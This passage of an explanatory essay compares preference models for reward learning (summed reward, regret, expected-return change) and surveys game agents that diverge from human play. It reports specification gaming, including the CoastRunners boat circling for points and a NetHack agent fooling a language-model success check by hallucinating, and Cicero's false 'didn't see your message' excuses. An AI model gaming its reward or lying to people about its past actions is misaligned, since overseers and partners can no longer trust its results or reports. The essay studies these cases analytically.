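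### Judging the result or the decisions

The standard assumption is that a judge adds up the rewards in each clip, by her own private reward function, and tends to favour the clip with the larger sum. If R₁ and R₂ are the two sums, then

P(prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

This is the logistic choice model again, applied to clips instead of routes.

The rival model assumes that people judge how good the decisions were. It uses *regret*, here for single decisions instead of whole levels:

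regret of a decision = value of the best available action − value of the action taken

Both values include everything expected to follow, assuming the best possible play from then on. A clip's regret is the total over its decisions, and the judge tends to favour the clip with less of it:

P(prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁))

Suppose a car has to reach a town. The cliff road takes 20 steps, and there is a 20% chance that a gust will blow the car over the edge at the end, however well it drives. The inland road takes 40 steps and is safe. The car gets a reward of 10 for arriving, −10 for going over the edge and −0.1 for each step. The total reward is therefore 6 on the inland road, while on the cliff road it is 8 if the car arrives and −12 if it doesn't, or 4 on average. Choosing the cliff road has a regret of 2.

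| Clip | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff road, car arrives | 8 | 2 |
| Cliff road, car goes over the edge | −12 | 2 |
| Inland road | 6 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that judges will prefer the lucky cliff drive to the inland drive 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the inland drive equally often. An agent trained on the judges' answers could learn opposite lessons about risk, depending on which model its designer used to interpret them.

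The regret model also makes the odd prediction that judges will be evenly split between the drive that arrives and the drive that ends at the bottom of the cliff. The driver made the same decision in both, so the two have the same regret, but most people would prefer the one that arrives. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues make a similar point about lotteries in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Summed reward reflects that winning is better than losing, while regret reflects that buying a ticket was a bad idea. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since the two together contain more information than either alone.

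A third model, *change in expected return*, scores a clip by adding its rewards to the reward expected after it, then subtracting the reward expected at its start. The lucky cliff drive scores 8 − 6 = 2, and the inland drive scores 0. As with summed reward, good luck raises a clip's score.

### Which model fits people's answers

Summed reward can rank clips wrongly even when chance plays no part, because it ignores where a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 for each step. One clip shows a single step away from the treasure and the other shows two steps towards it. The sums are −1 and −2, so the model ranks the step away higher.

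Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that a 2022 study led by Knox found that regret matched people's answers better than summed reward did, and led to learned rewards closer to what people wanted. But the study's tasks involved no chance, and without chance, regret and change in expected return are always equal. The result is therefore good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, though it doesn't show whether they would mark down a lucky drive along the cliff.

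In their own study, revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to whichever model the learning program assumes. Participants first learned the rewards in a small delivery game, then compared pairs of routes. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

- Displaying each route's summed reward or regret moved answers towards the displayed measure. About 40 people took part in each group.
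- Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked, with ten people per group. When the comparisons came from a different game, the training still worked for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game had tired people out.
- Changing only the question had a small effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards summed reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not by a statistically significant amount. These groups had nine people each.

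The preferences of untrained people in the new game fitted the regret model better than those of trained people fitted the summed-reward model. This suggests that regret, or change in expected return, is closer than summed reward to how people judge play without training.

One follow-up did include chance, in the form of tunnels that carried the vehicle to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good gamble far from the goal and a bad one close to it. Asking about decision-making again had no significant effect. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to bring out change in expected return, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret. With ten people per group, and tests that compare individual answers instead of people, this is too little evidence to settle how judges treat luck.

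Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. This is useful for training an agent, but it makes the answers harder to use as a measure of human judgement. If a judge has been taught to add up rewards, her approval of a risky run partly reflects that training. Untrained judges' answers also depend on the question, since "what people approve of" could mean the result they like or the decision they respect. The researchers also cite work in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a program, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

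### When judges are wrong about the agent or the game

In the car example, the danger came from the wind. If it comes from the driver instead, the right answer depends on the driver's skill. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a cliff road. For a perfect driver, the shorter road is the better choice and has no regret. For a clumsy driver, it may be a disaster, and a judge who prefers it because she assumes perfect driving can train the agent to drive off the cliff.

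One proposal is to replace the best possible play in the regret formula with the play that the judge expects from this agent. In the simplest example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a second choice that either wins 10 or loses 10. The risky action is worth taking only if the agent will choose correctly more than half the time. Two judges with the same priorities should therefore disagree about the risky action if only one of them trusts the agent to choose correctly that often.

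In their experiment with people, changing beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed the preferences people gave. In simulations, training often went worse when judges assumed a perfect agent. Judges should therefore answer with a realistic idea of how well the agent will play after training, which they can hardly know from two clips. Inferring judges' priorities from their answers is difficult for the same reason as inferring them from jumps, since someone who disapproves of a jump may be cautious or may just underrate the jumper.

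Judges can also misunderstand the game. If people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, an agent may learn that they prefer longer routes. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether such beliefs affect feedback, in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped plan a route for Elfie, an elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into any holes. Some read that the ground was stable and others that it was extremely slippery. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw Elfie walk, so participants had no chance to correct their beliefs.

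People gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a planned route, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan. The researchers had calculated the best routes for stable and slippery ground, and measured how close each person's feedback came to each. The warning moved feedback towards the cautious route by about one standard deviation in total, a large effect, whether the pictures showed grass or ice. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback.

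People's own ratings of how likely Elfie was to slip accounted for between a third and just over half of the shift. The rest may have come from participants doing what they thought the warning called for, although the researchers worded it as a description of the ground, not as advice. The experiment clearly shows that beliefs about danger change feedback, but it doesn't measure how often judges hold false beliefs in ordinary games, because the researchers supplied the beliefs here.

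Watching the agent play might correct some of a judge's mistakes, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious judge may never let the agent try the move that would prove her wrong. One successful run along the edge is also weak evidence that the edge is safe.

Marklund and Van Roy address this problem with the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the judge's own estimate of future reward, right or wrong, to the rewards in the clip. Suppose the judge in the treasure example wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the map reappears on the right, next to the treasure. She will prefer the step to the left. A program that uses the regret model and an accurate map would infer that something valuable is on the left. A program that uses the bootstrapped model can attribute her preference to a mistaken estimate of future reward, and still infer that she wants the treasure.

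They prove that this separation works under certain assumptions and demonstrate it in simulations, without human judges. The separation should help most with short clips. If a clip shows a whole walk along the cliff, the judge has nothing left to predict, so her false belief can't affect her choice and the program would have to attribute her dislike of the edge to her reward.

### From people's answers to an agent's attitude to risk

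Research on preference comparisons provides little evidence about whether agents pick up their judges' attitude to risk. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately leave risk aversion out of all three of their models. We can still work out what the standard method would do at the pit of spikes.

Suppose judges compare clips of whole crossings. They prefer a fast crossing to a slow one 60% of the time, and a fast crossing to a death 99% of the time. For the summed-reward formula to produce those percentages, a fast crossing must be worth 0.41 more than a slow one (the natural logarithm of 60/40) and 4.60 more than a death (the logarithm of 99/1). If the ledges are perfectly safe, an agent trained on this reward should jump whenever its risk of dying is below

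0.41 / 4.60 = 9%

The 9% figure comes from how consistently the judges answered two questions about guaranteed outcomes, not from a question about risk. If they had preferred the fast crossing to a death only 90% of the time, perhaps because they were tired and sometimes pressed the wrong button, the break-even risk would be 18%. If they had preferred it 99.9% of the time, the break-even risk would be 6%. Careless judges would therefore train an agent that takes more risks than one trained by careful judges with the same priorities.

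If the judges never prefer a play that ends in death, no finite penalty fits their answers perfectly, and the size of the fitted penalty depends on how the programmer keeps it from growing without limit. It would be better to show judges the gamble itself, for example 20 attempts at the jump beside 20 trips along the ledges, with deaths in their true proportion. This would adapt the method of testing a reward against a person's gambles to preference judgments.

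A judge also risks nothing when she approves of a jump, so her answer may not predict what she would do with her own last life. Evidence from Coins is somewhat reassuring about hypothetical answers. McKee and colleagues report that the preferences people stated in their first two studies corresponded closely to the paid choices of partner in their third. But different people took part in each study, so the result shows that similar impressions lie behind both kinds of preference. It doesn't show that a person's answer predicts her own choice. The choice also concerned a partner's behaviour, not a risk of dying.

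### Tuning an agent in Bleeding Edge

The cloned agents in Bleeding Edge played quite differently from people. Asking people what they want might close the gap. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, built most of what is needed to test this. They started with a network that had learned to copy 9,875 hours of human play, and tried to make it run to a particular one of three launch pads at the start of a match.

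The copied agent reached one of the three pads in 56% of runs. Further training on 300 good human examples raised this to 89%, split fairly evenly among the pads. The researchers then compared the agent's runs in pairs, fitted a reward to the comparisons and trained the agent on it. About 100 comparisons, which a person could label in under an hour, were enough to predict over 90% of preferences between new runs. After about a day of play, the agent reliably went to the left pad.

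However, a rule made these comparisons, not a person. It put the chosen pad first, then the other pads, then failure, and ranked shorter runs above longer ones within each group. The experiment shows that training can give an agent a preference that someone has already specified. It doesn't test whether real players would agree with one another, notice what matters or approve of the finished agent. The launch area also involved no trade-off between speed and danger.

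After the same amount of training, the agent reached the right-hand pad only about 40% of the time. Just 1% of the earlier runs that had reached this pad began at the starting points on the right, so from those points the agent almost never did what would earn a reward. Having the agent copy the best fifth of its own runs before further training fixed this. The same problem could easily arise with priorities. If an agent never climbs the ledges, judges never see a clip of it doing so, and their preference for ledges can't influence its training.

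The researchers' rule always gave the same answer, so the rewards for the best and worst runs tended to grow too large. The researchers added a mathematical penalty to limit them. In a game with deaths, a penalty like this would also help determine how much danger the agent accepts.

A researcher could test whether asking people closes the gap between the agent and human players by having players compare clips of fighting and fleeing, retraining the agent on their answers, and placing it on the same fight-flight map as before. She would also have to ask the players whether they liked the retrained agent, since people may want a teammate that behaves quite differently from themselves.

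### What players want from a teammate

Players of Honor of Kings, a mobile game in which two teams of five fight across a map, seem to want more than to win. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 30 experienced players chose up to five goals from a list of eight and could add their own. A high MVP score, which rates a player's individual performance, got more votes than victory. The other three goals in the top five were taking part in the team's fights, highlight moments and collecting resources.

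Having few deaths was on the list but didn't make the top five. This is only weak evidence that players care little about survival, because a death probably also lowers the MVP score and the chance of winning. The votes only rank the goals, so they don't show how many deaths a player would accept for one more highlight.

Gao and colleagues then trained an agent to serve the four goals other than victory. They did this with rewards for the goals, without preference comparisons. They began with Wukong, an agent trained to win. When they simply added the human partner's rewards to Wukong's own, the agent followed its partner around all game to share in the fights and highlights, and its team won far less often. It was collecting credit for things the partner would have achieved anyway. The researchers' solution was to count only the *gain*:

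gain = partner's expected reward after the agent's action − partner's expected reward with the original agent

The same 30 people, half from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%, each played 20 matches with a mix of the two kinds of teammate, without knowing which was which. Afterwards they rated the experience from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect).

| | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, retrained agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, retrained agent |
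|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights per match | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Rating of the experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

Ratings rose by more than a point in both groups while the win rate fell, even though participants earned $5 a match and another $2 for winning. The fall in wins is too small to be sure of from these matches alone, but the researchers saw a slight fall in simulated games too. The rise in ratings is large enough to take seriously, though the wording of the study may have encouraged people to give higher ratings to the agent that visibly helped. Participants were told in the instructions that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, and one of the questions was about how well the teammates had done so.

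An agent trained only to win therefore served the game's official objective better than it served its teammates. The designer's intent is less clear, since a studio presumably wants its customers to enjoy themselves as well as win. The agent can switch between helping its partner and trying to win, depending on how well the match is going, and human preference sets the switching point.

In the warmth and competence experiments in Coins, people's preference for an agent depended partly on how many points they scored with it. In the first study, each extra point that participants scored with one agent rather than another raised the odds of preferring it by about 12%. Participants' scores predicted their preferences with a fit of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for perceived warmth and competence. In the third study, where participants chose a partner, the fit was 0.10 for score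 and 0.24 for warmth and competence.

Warmth mattered much more than competence to participants' preferences. Between two agents that seemed equally warm, participants in the first two studies slightly preferred the one that seemed less competent, and in the third study competence made no clear difference. The warmth ratings may partly measure liking, since the same people rated both within minutes of each other. However, people consistently saw the prosocial agents as warmer than the selfish ones, so the ratings also reflected a real difference in the agents' priorities.

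The agents' priorities sometimes affected how people felt and played. Some participants felt guilty about exploiting the generous agents, and one tried not to take many points from a partner that had been "too nice". The selfish agents made people angry, including one who wanted to download the program and erase the character from the game.

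## Cases from full-scale games where agents and people part ways

People can only state preferences about play they have seen or imagined, and some of the best-known disagreements between agents and people came to light when researchers watched a trained agent do something they had never thought of. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 such surprises from across machine learning, many of them from games, in *AI Finds A Way*. They chose the stories because they are striking, and agents that behave as expected rarely get written up, so the cases can't show how often agents and people disagree. They can help explain why, because a detailed account of one agent can reveal whether the disagreement came from the reward, the agent's attitude to risk or people's mistaken beliefs about the game.

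### Scores that miss the point of the game

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent rewarded for its score, which the researchers assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

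The circling is clearly *specification gaming*, which means earning the stated reward in a way its designer did not want. It probably differs from human play, since OpenAI expects the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. But OpenAI doesn't say in the post what the human players were told to do, and some might have found the lagoon if they had been paid by the point.

The fires and crashes tell us little about the agent's attitude to danger, even though they look reckless. OpenAI doesn't mention the agent losing points for crashing, and if it lost none, it gave up nothing by crashing.

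DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to going in circles. Targets along the route can work well for people because they already want to win the race and treat the points as a bonus, but the agent had no such goal. OpenAI suggests supplying that goal by inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warns that the agent could learn the wrong trade-offs from them. If leaving the road brings only a small penalty in those racing games, the agent might treat it as equally harmless where the consequences are more serious.

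A faulty reward can also make an agent look timid, even if it has no fear of what lies ahead. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents in a 2021 competition commonly trained on the game's score, which also rises with each monster killed. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, killing monsters. In Pokémon Red, an agent rewarded for every new-looking screen lingered in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. It began to explore the rest of the map once its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new.

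Basing rewards on a language model's knowledge doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In another NetHack experiment, researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to train an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent passed the success check in 40% of its attempts without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, and waited for a nearby monster to take on the Oracle's appearance, which the check counted as finding the Oracle.

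### Giving up a life for points

The clearest case of an agent giving up a life for points comes from the Atari game Qbert, where players jump between platforms while enemies chase them. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained agents with an evolution strategy, an alternative to standard reinforcement learning. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each play a game, and combined the changes from the 50 that scored best. Only the game score shaped the policy, as in ordinary reward training.

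One agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to win back the life it had just lost. The agent then repeated this.

The agent lost almost nothing by dying, because it gained a new life each time, so its behaviour doesn't show that it was completely indifferent to death. The strategy was also possible only because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after a death, so that agents could learn plans that spanned several lives. If the first death had ended the episode, the agent could not have gained anything from the extra life. The behaviour goes against the aim of completing levels, but a player chasing a high score might well admire it. The researchers didn't test whether people would play this way or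 approve of it.

Two of their other agents also died, but unlike the Qbert agent, they weren't making a trade. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear to collect points for killing them, but it couldn't detect when the invincibility ran out. In Seaquest, most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon died because it didn't notice that its oxygen was low. This strategy was easy to find, and training failed to improve on it.

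Accepting harm for a larger gain can also be good play by human standards. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that stands at the edge of the stage and lets the computer opponent attack twice. The first attack hits, which slightly reduces the agent's reward. The second misses and carries the opponent over the edge to its death, which earns the agent a large reward. Agents trained with a different algorithm reached a similar average reward by attacking and counter-attacking, much as people do. The amount of harm an agent accepts can therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

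### Bold play in Diplomacy

Agents and people can also disagree about risk when both aim to win. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and reveal their moves at the same time. A player who controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents two versions of an agent called Diplodocus, built for a form of the game in which players can't talk.

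Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop another Diplomacy agent, described several of its strategies to Dharna and colleagues. Playing Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, the agent built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its western border open to France. Playing England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later retook the homeland and finished in an extremely strong position.

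Zijlstra thinks experienced players could raise their average results by committing as early as Diplodocus does. He still won't copy its full German opening, which he finds "uncomfortably committal", because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Dharna and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern, in which reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most on average, while people often give more weight to the worst outcome. They think agents can therefore play in ways that experts find uncomfortably risky.

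### Do people really weigh the worst case?

The scoring rule explains part of the boldness. If a game ends in a draw, the rule used to train Diplodocus gives each player

score = own centres² / sum of every player's centres²

Suppose a player holds 8 centres and her two remaining rivals hold 13 each, so her score is 64/402, or 16%. She considers an attack that is equally likely to leave her with 4 centres or 12, with her rivals sharing the rest equally. Those outcomes score 3% and 37%, an average of 20%. The attack wins her no centres on average but raises her expected score by four percentage points. Anyone who wants a high average score should therefore attack, even if they have no taste for risk.

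Another common rule splits a draw equally among the survivors, whatever they hold. Under that rule the attack gains nothing if all three players survive, and even a small chance of elimination makes it a mistake. A player who learned the game under equal shares would have good reason to be more careful than Diplodocus. One expert who reviewed its games thought that one version "goes for broke a bit too much" for tournament play, but suspected that it was playing for the score of each game rather than for the tournament.

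The differences between the two versions also count against a simple contrast between averages and worst cases. Both versions learned to balance the expected score against staying close to human play:

value = expected score − λ × distance from human play

Ignoring a term that fades as the calculation proceeds, the chance of choosing a move is proportional to

(share of people who would choose it) × e^(expected score / λ)

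Suppose 10% of people would choose a bold move over a safe one, and the bold move would add one percentage point to the expected score. The agent chooses the bold move 11% of the time when λ is 0.1, 23% of the time when λ is 0.01, and nearly always when λ is 0.0001.

During training, Diplodocus-Low used λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, while Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1 and so stayed closer to human play. In the tournament, both chose their moves with the same low λ after the first turn, so any difference in style came mainly from training. Three experts reviewed anonymised games by each version. One, who said Diplodocus-Low went for broke, called Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring". Another thought Diplodocus-Low was very weak because it abandoned its position for "questionable adventures", while the third judged Diplodocus-Low the strongest agent. Each expert saw a different set of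 seven games per agent, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The two versions nonetheless scored about the same against people. The tournament had 62 human players, and each game had one agent and six people. The table compares the agents with two people who played about as many games and finished in the top eight. Bakhtin and colleagues published average scores with standard errors. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of games gives a rough measure of how much a player's scores varied from game to game.

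| Player | Games | Average score | Standard deviation of single games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | about 28 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | about 28 points |
| One person | 57 | 22% | about 23 points |
| Another person | 51 | 17% | about 21 points |

The agents' results varied a little more than these two people's, as the explanation predicts. But the published errors are rounded to whole points, and a player who wins more often tends to have more variable results anyway. The "boring" version's results also varied about as much as the bold one's. At least in this tournament, a high average didn't require the style that experts found risky.

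### Overbets in poker

Dharna and colleagues' other main example is Libratus, a program that beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. Noam Brown, one of its makers, recalled that people usually bet $25 to $100 into a $100 pot, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. The professionals could spend five minutes deciding whether to call such a bet, even with the second-best possible hand.

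A simplified calculation shows why a bet like this can make sense. Suppose the pot is $100 and a player bets an amount B, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Her opponent can fold, or pay B to see the cards. Calling wins 100 + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise, so it breaks even when the share of bluffs is

B / (100 + 2B)

A player who bets $100 can bluff one third of the time without giving her opponent a profitable reply, and a player who bets $10,000 can bluff 49.8% of the time. An opponent who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent between calling and folding. Most people facing the $10,000 bet would find the decision very unpleasant, because they would be risking $10,000 on what is nearly a coin toss.

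Libratus is a poor example of a program that ignores the worst case, because its kind of strategy accepts bad luck with the cards but guards against the worst possible opponent. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in balanced two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play methods aim for a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* likewise compares Libratus's play to avoiding the worst outcome, since it could lose any particular hand but was likely to come out ahead over time. The match lasted 120,000 hands, so a single large loss mattered much less than it would in a seven-player game that takes hours.

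Libratus may not be a typical reward-trained agent either. Dharna and colleagues call it neural-network-based, but Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, don't describe any of its three main components as a neural network. Those components are a strategy calculated in advance for a simplified game, a method for working out the details during play, and a module that improves the strategy in response to opponents.

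The professionals also had reasons other than fear of a large loss to avoid overbets. Brown says that strong players associated overbets with bad players, who bet everything for no good reason. Dong Kim, who did best of the four professionals, told an interviewer that people usually use one or two bet sizes while Libratus mixed 10 or 15. The Christian Science Monitor quotes him calling this "way too complicated" for a person to do correctly. The players' incentives also differed from the program's, because Carnegie Mellon divided a $200,000 purse among them based on performance.

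The professionals' response helps to separate these explanations. They said they would use more overbets, and according to Brown the tactic has since become much more popular in high-stakes games. They seem to have underestimated how well overbets work. If they had avoided them mainly because they couldn't bear the possible loss, seeing the tactic work would have changed their play less.

Zijlstra changed only part of his play. When he is under attack, he now heads for easily defended areas, as Diplodocus does, instead of protecting his home centres. He still refuses the German opening, although he expects that it would improve his average score, because he prefers more consistent results. Dharna and colleagues attribute the same priority to people in general. His refusal is the best evidence for their explanation in these cases, but it comes from one player.

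Diplodocus and Libratus both won, as their designers wanted, but their strategies differed from those people used and, at least at first, from what many experts considered good play.

### When Go players changed their minds

The best-known case of experts coming to accept an agent's way of playing is from Go. On move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls that players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the person placing the stones for the program had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits the pattern the stone helped form in the middle of the board.

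One move in a game that the agent won is weak evidence that the agent was right, especially when its makers are the ones reporting it. Corner openings provide stronger evidence. Go players have refined these sequences, called *joseki*, over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned by playing itself, rediscovered the human sequences during 40 days of training and then replaced some of them with new ones. According to Silver, top players now study the program's versions and use them in competition. Marc Lanctot, who also worked on AlphaGo, cites a 2023 study finding that human players had improved by learning from such programs.

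The players and the program had the same goal of winning but disagreed about which moves would achieve it, and the players changed their beliefs rather than their priorities. A preference comparison would not have distinguished this from a disagreement about priorities. A panel of experts who saw move 37 when it was played might have marked it as a mistake, and an agent trained on their answers would have learned to avoid it. The same panel might well have approved of the move a few years later. Human judgement is therefore a less stable standard in games where people are still learning what works.

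People can also come to agree with an agent because it keeps winning, without understanding much about why. This matters less in Go, where the result settles who played better, than in games where players care about how someone wins.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Diplomacy players expect certain conduct from each other that the rules don't require. The agent DORA learned the game only by playing itself. It played better than people in a two-player version, but in a seven-player tournament with people it averaged 13%, slightly less than an equal share of about 14%.

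One expert noted that DORA didn't account for vindictiveness. It seemed to expect opponents always to make their best move, whereas people who have been attacked may retaliate even when they have better options. Another said that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that such differences arise because there are many possible conventions for cooperating, and copies of one agent can settle on ones that people don't use. As training continued, agents that weren't trained to stay close to human play became worse at predicting human moves.

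Diplodocus took advantage of the conventions players use to signal their intentions. In a game against Zijlstra, who was playing Austria, it moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units in ways that had no tactical use, a recognised signal that a player wants to cooperate. When he began to work with it and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

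Betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy, so the attack doesn't clearly break any of the three human standards. All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, but they didn't agree on which version. One chose Diplodocus-High, while another said it was the agent he would least like to work with because it seemed "very much in it for itself".

Cicero, the agent that Zijlstra helped to develop, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its designers made it send messages that matched its plans, because a player who lies often soon loses everyone's trust. When Cicero planned a move that another player would dislike, it first generated honest messages about the plan. A filter then rejected these messages because sending them would hurt Cicero's position, so it sent none.

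On the next turn, Cicero would quite often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra thinks it learned this by imitating people in its training data, who often say such things after a silence. Many players forgave this as an honest mistake and kept working with Cicero, at least the first time. Dharna and colleagues count the excuse as a high-risk strategy, since using it too often would destroy an ally's trust. If Zijlstra is right, the excuse matches human play, but it also raises a question of honesty. The designers had required Cicero to be truthful about its plans, and the excuse was a false statement about the past.
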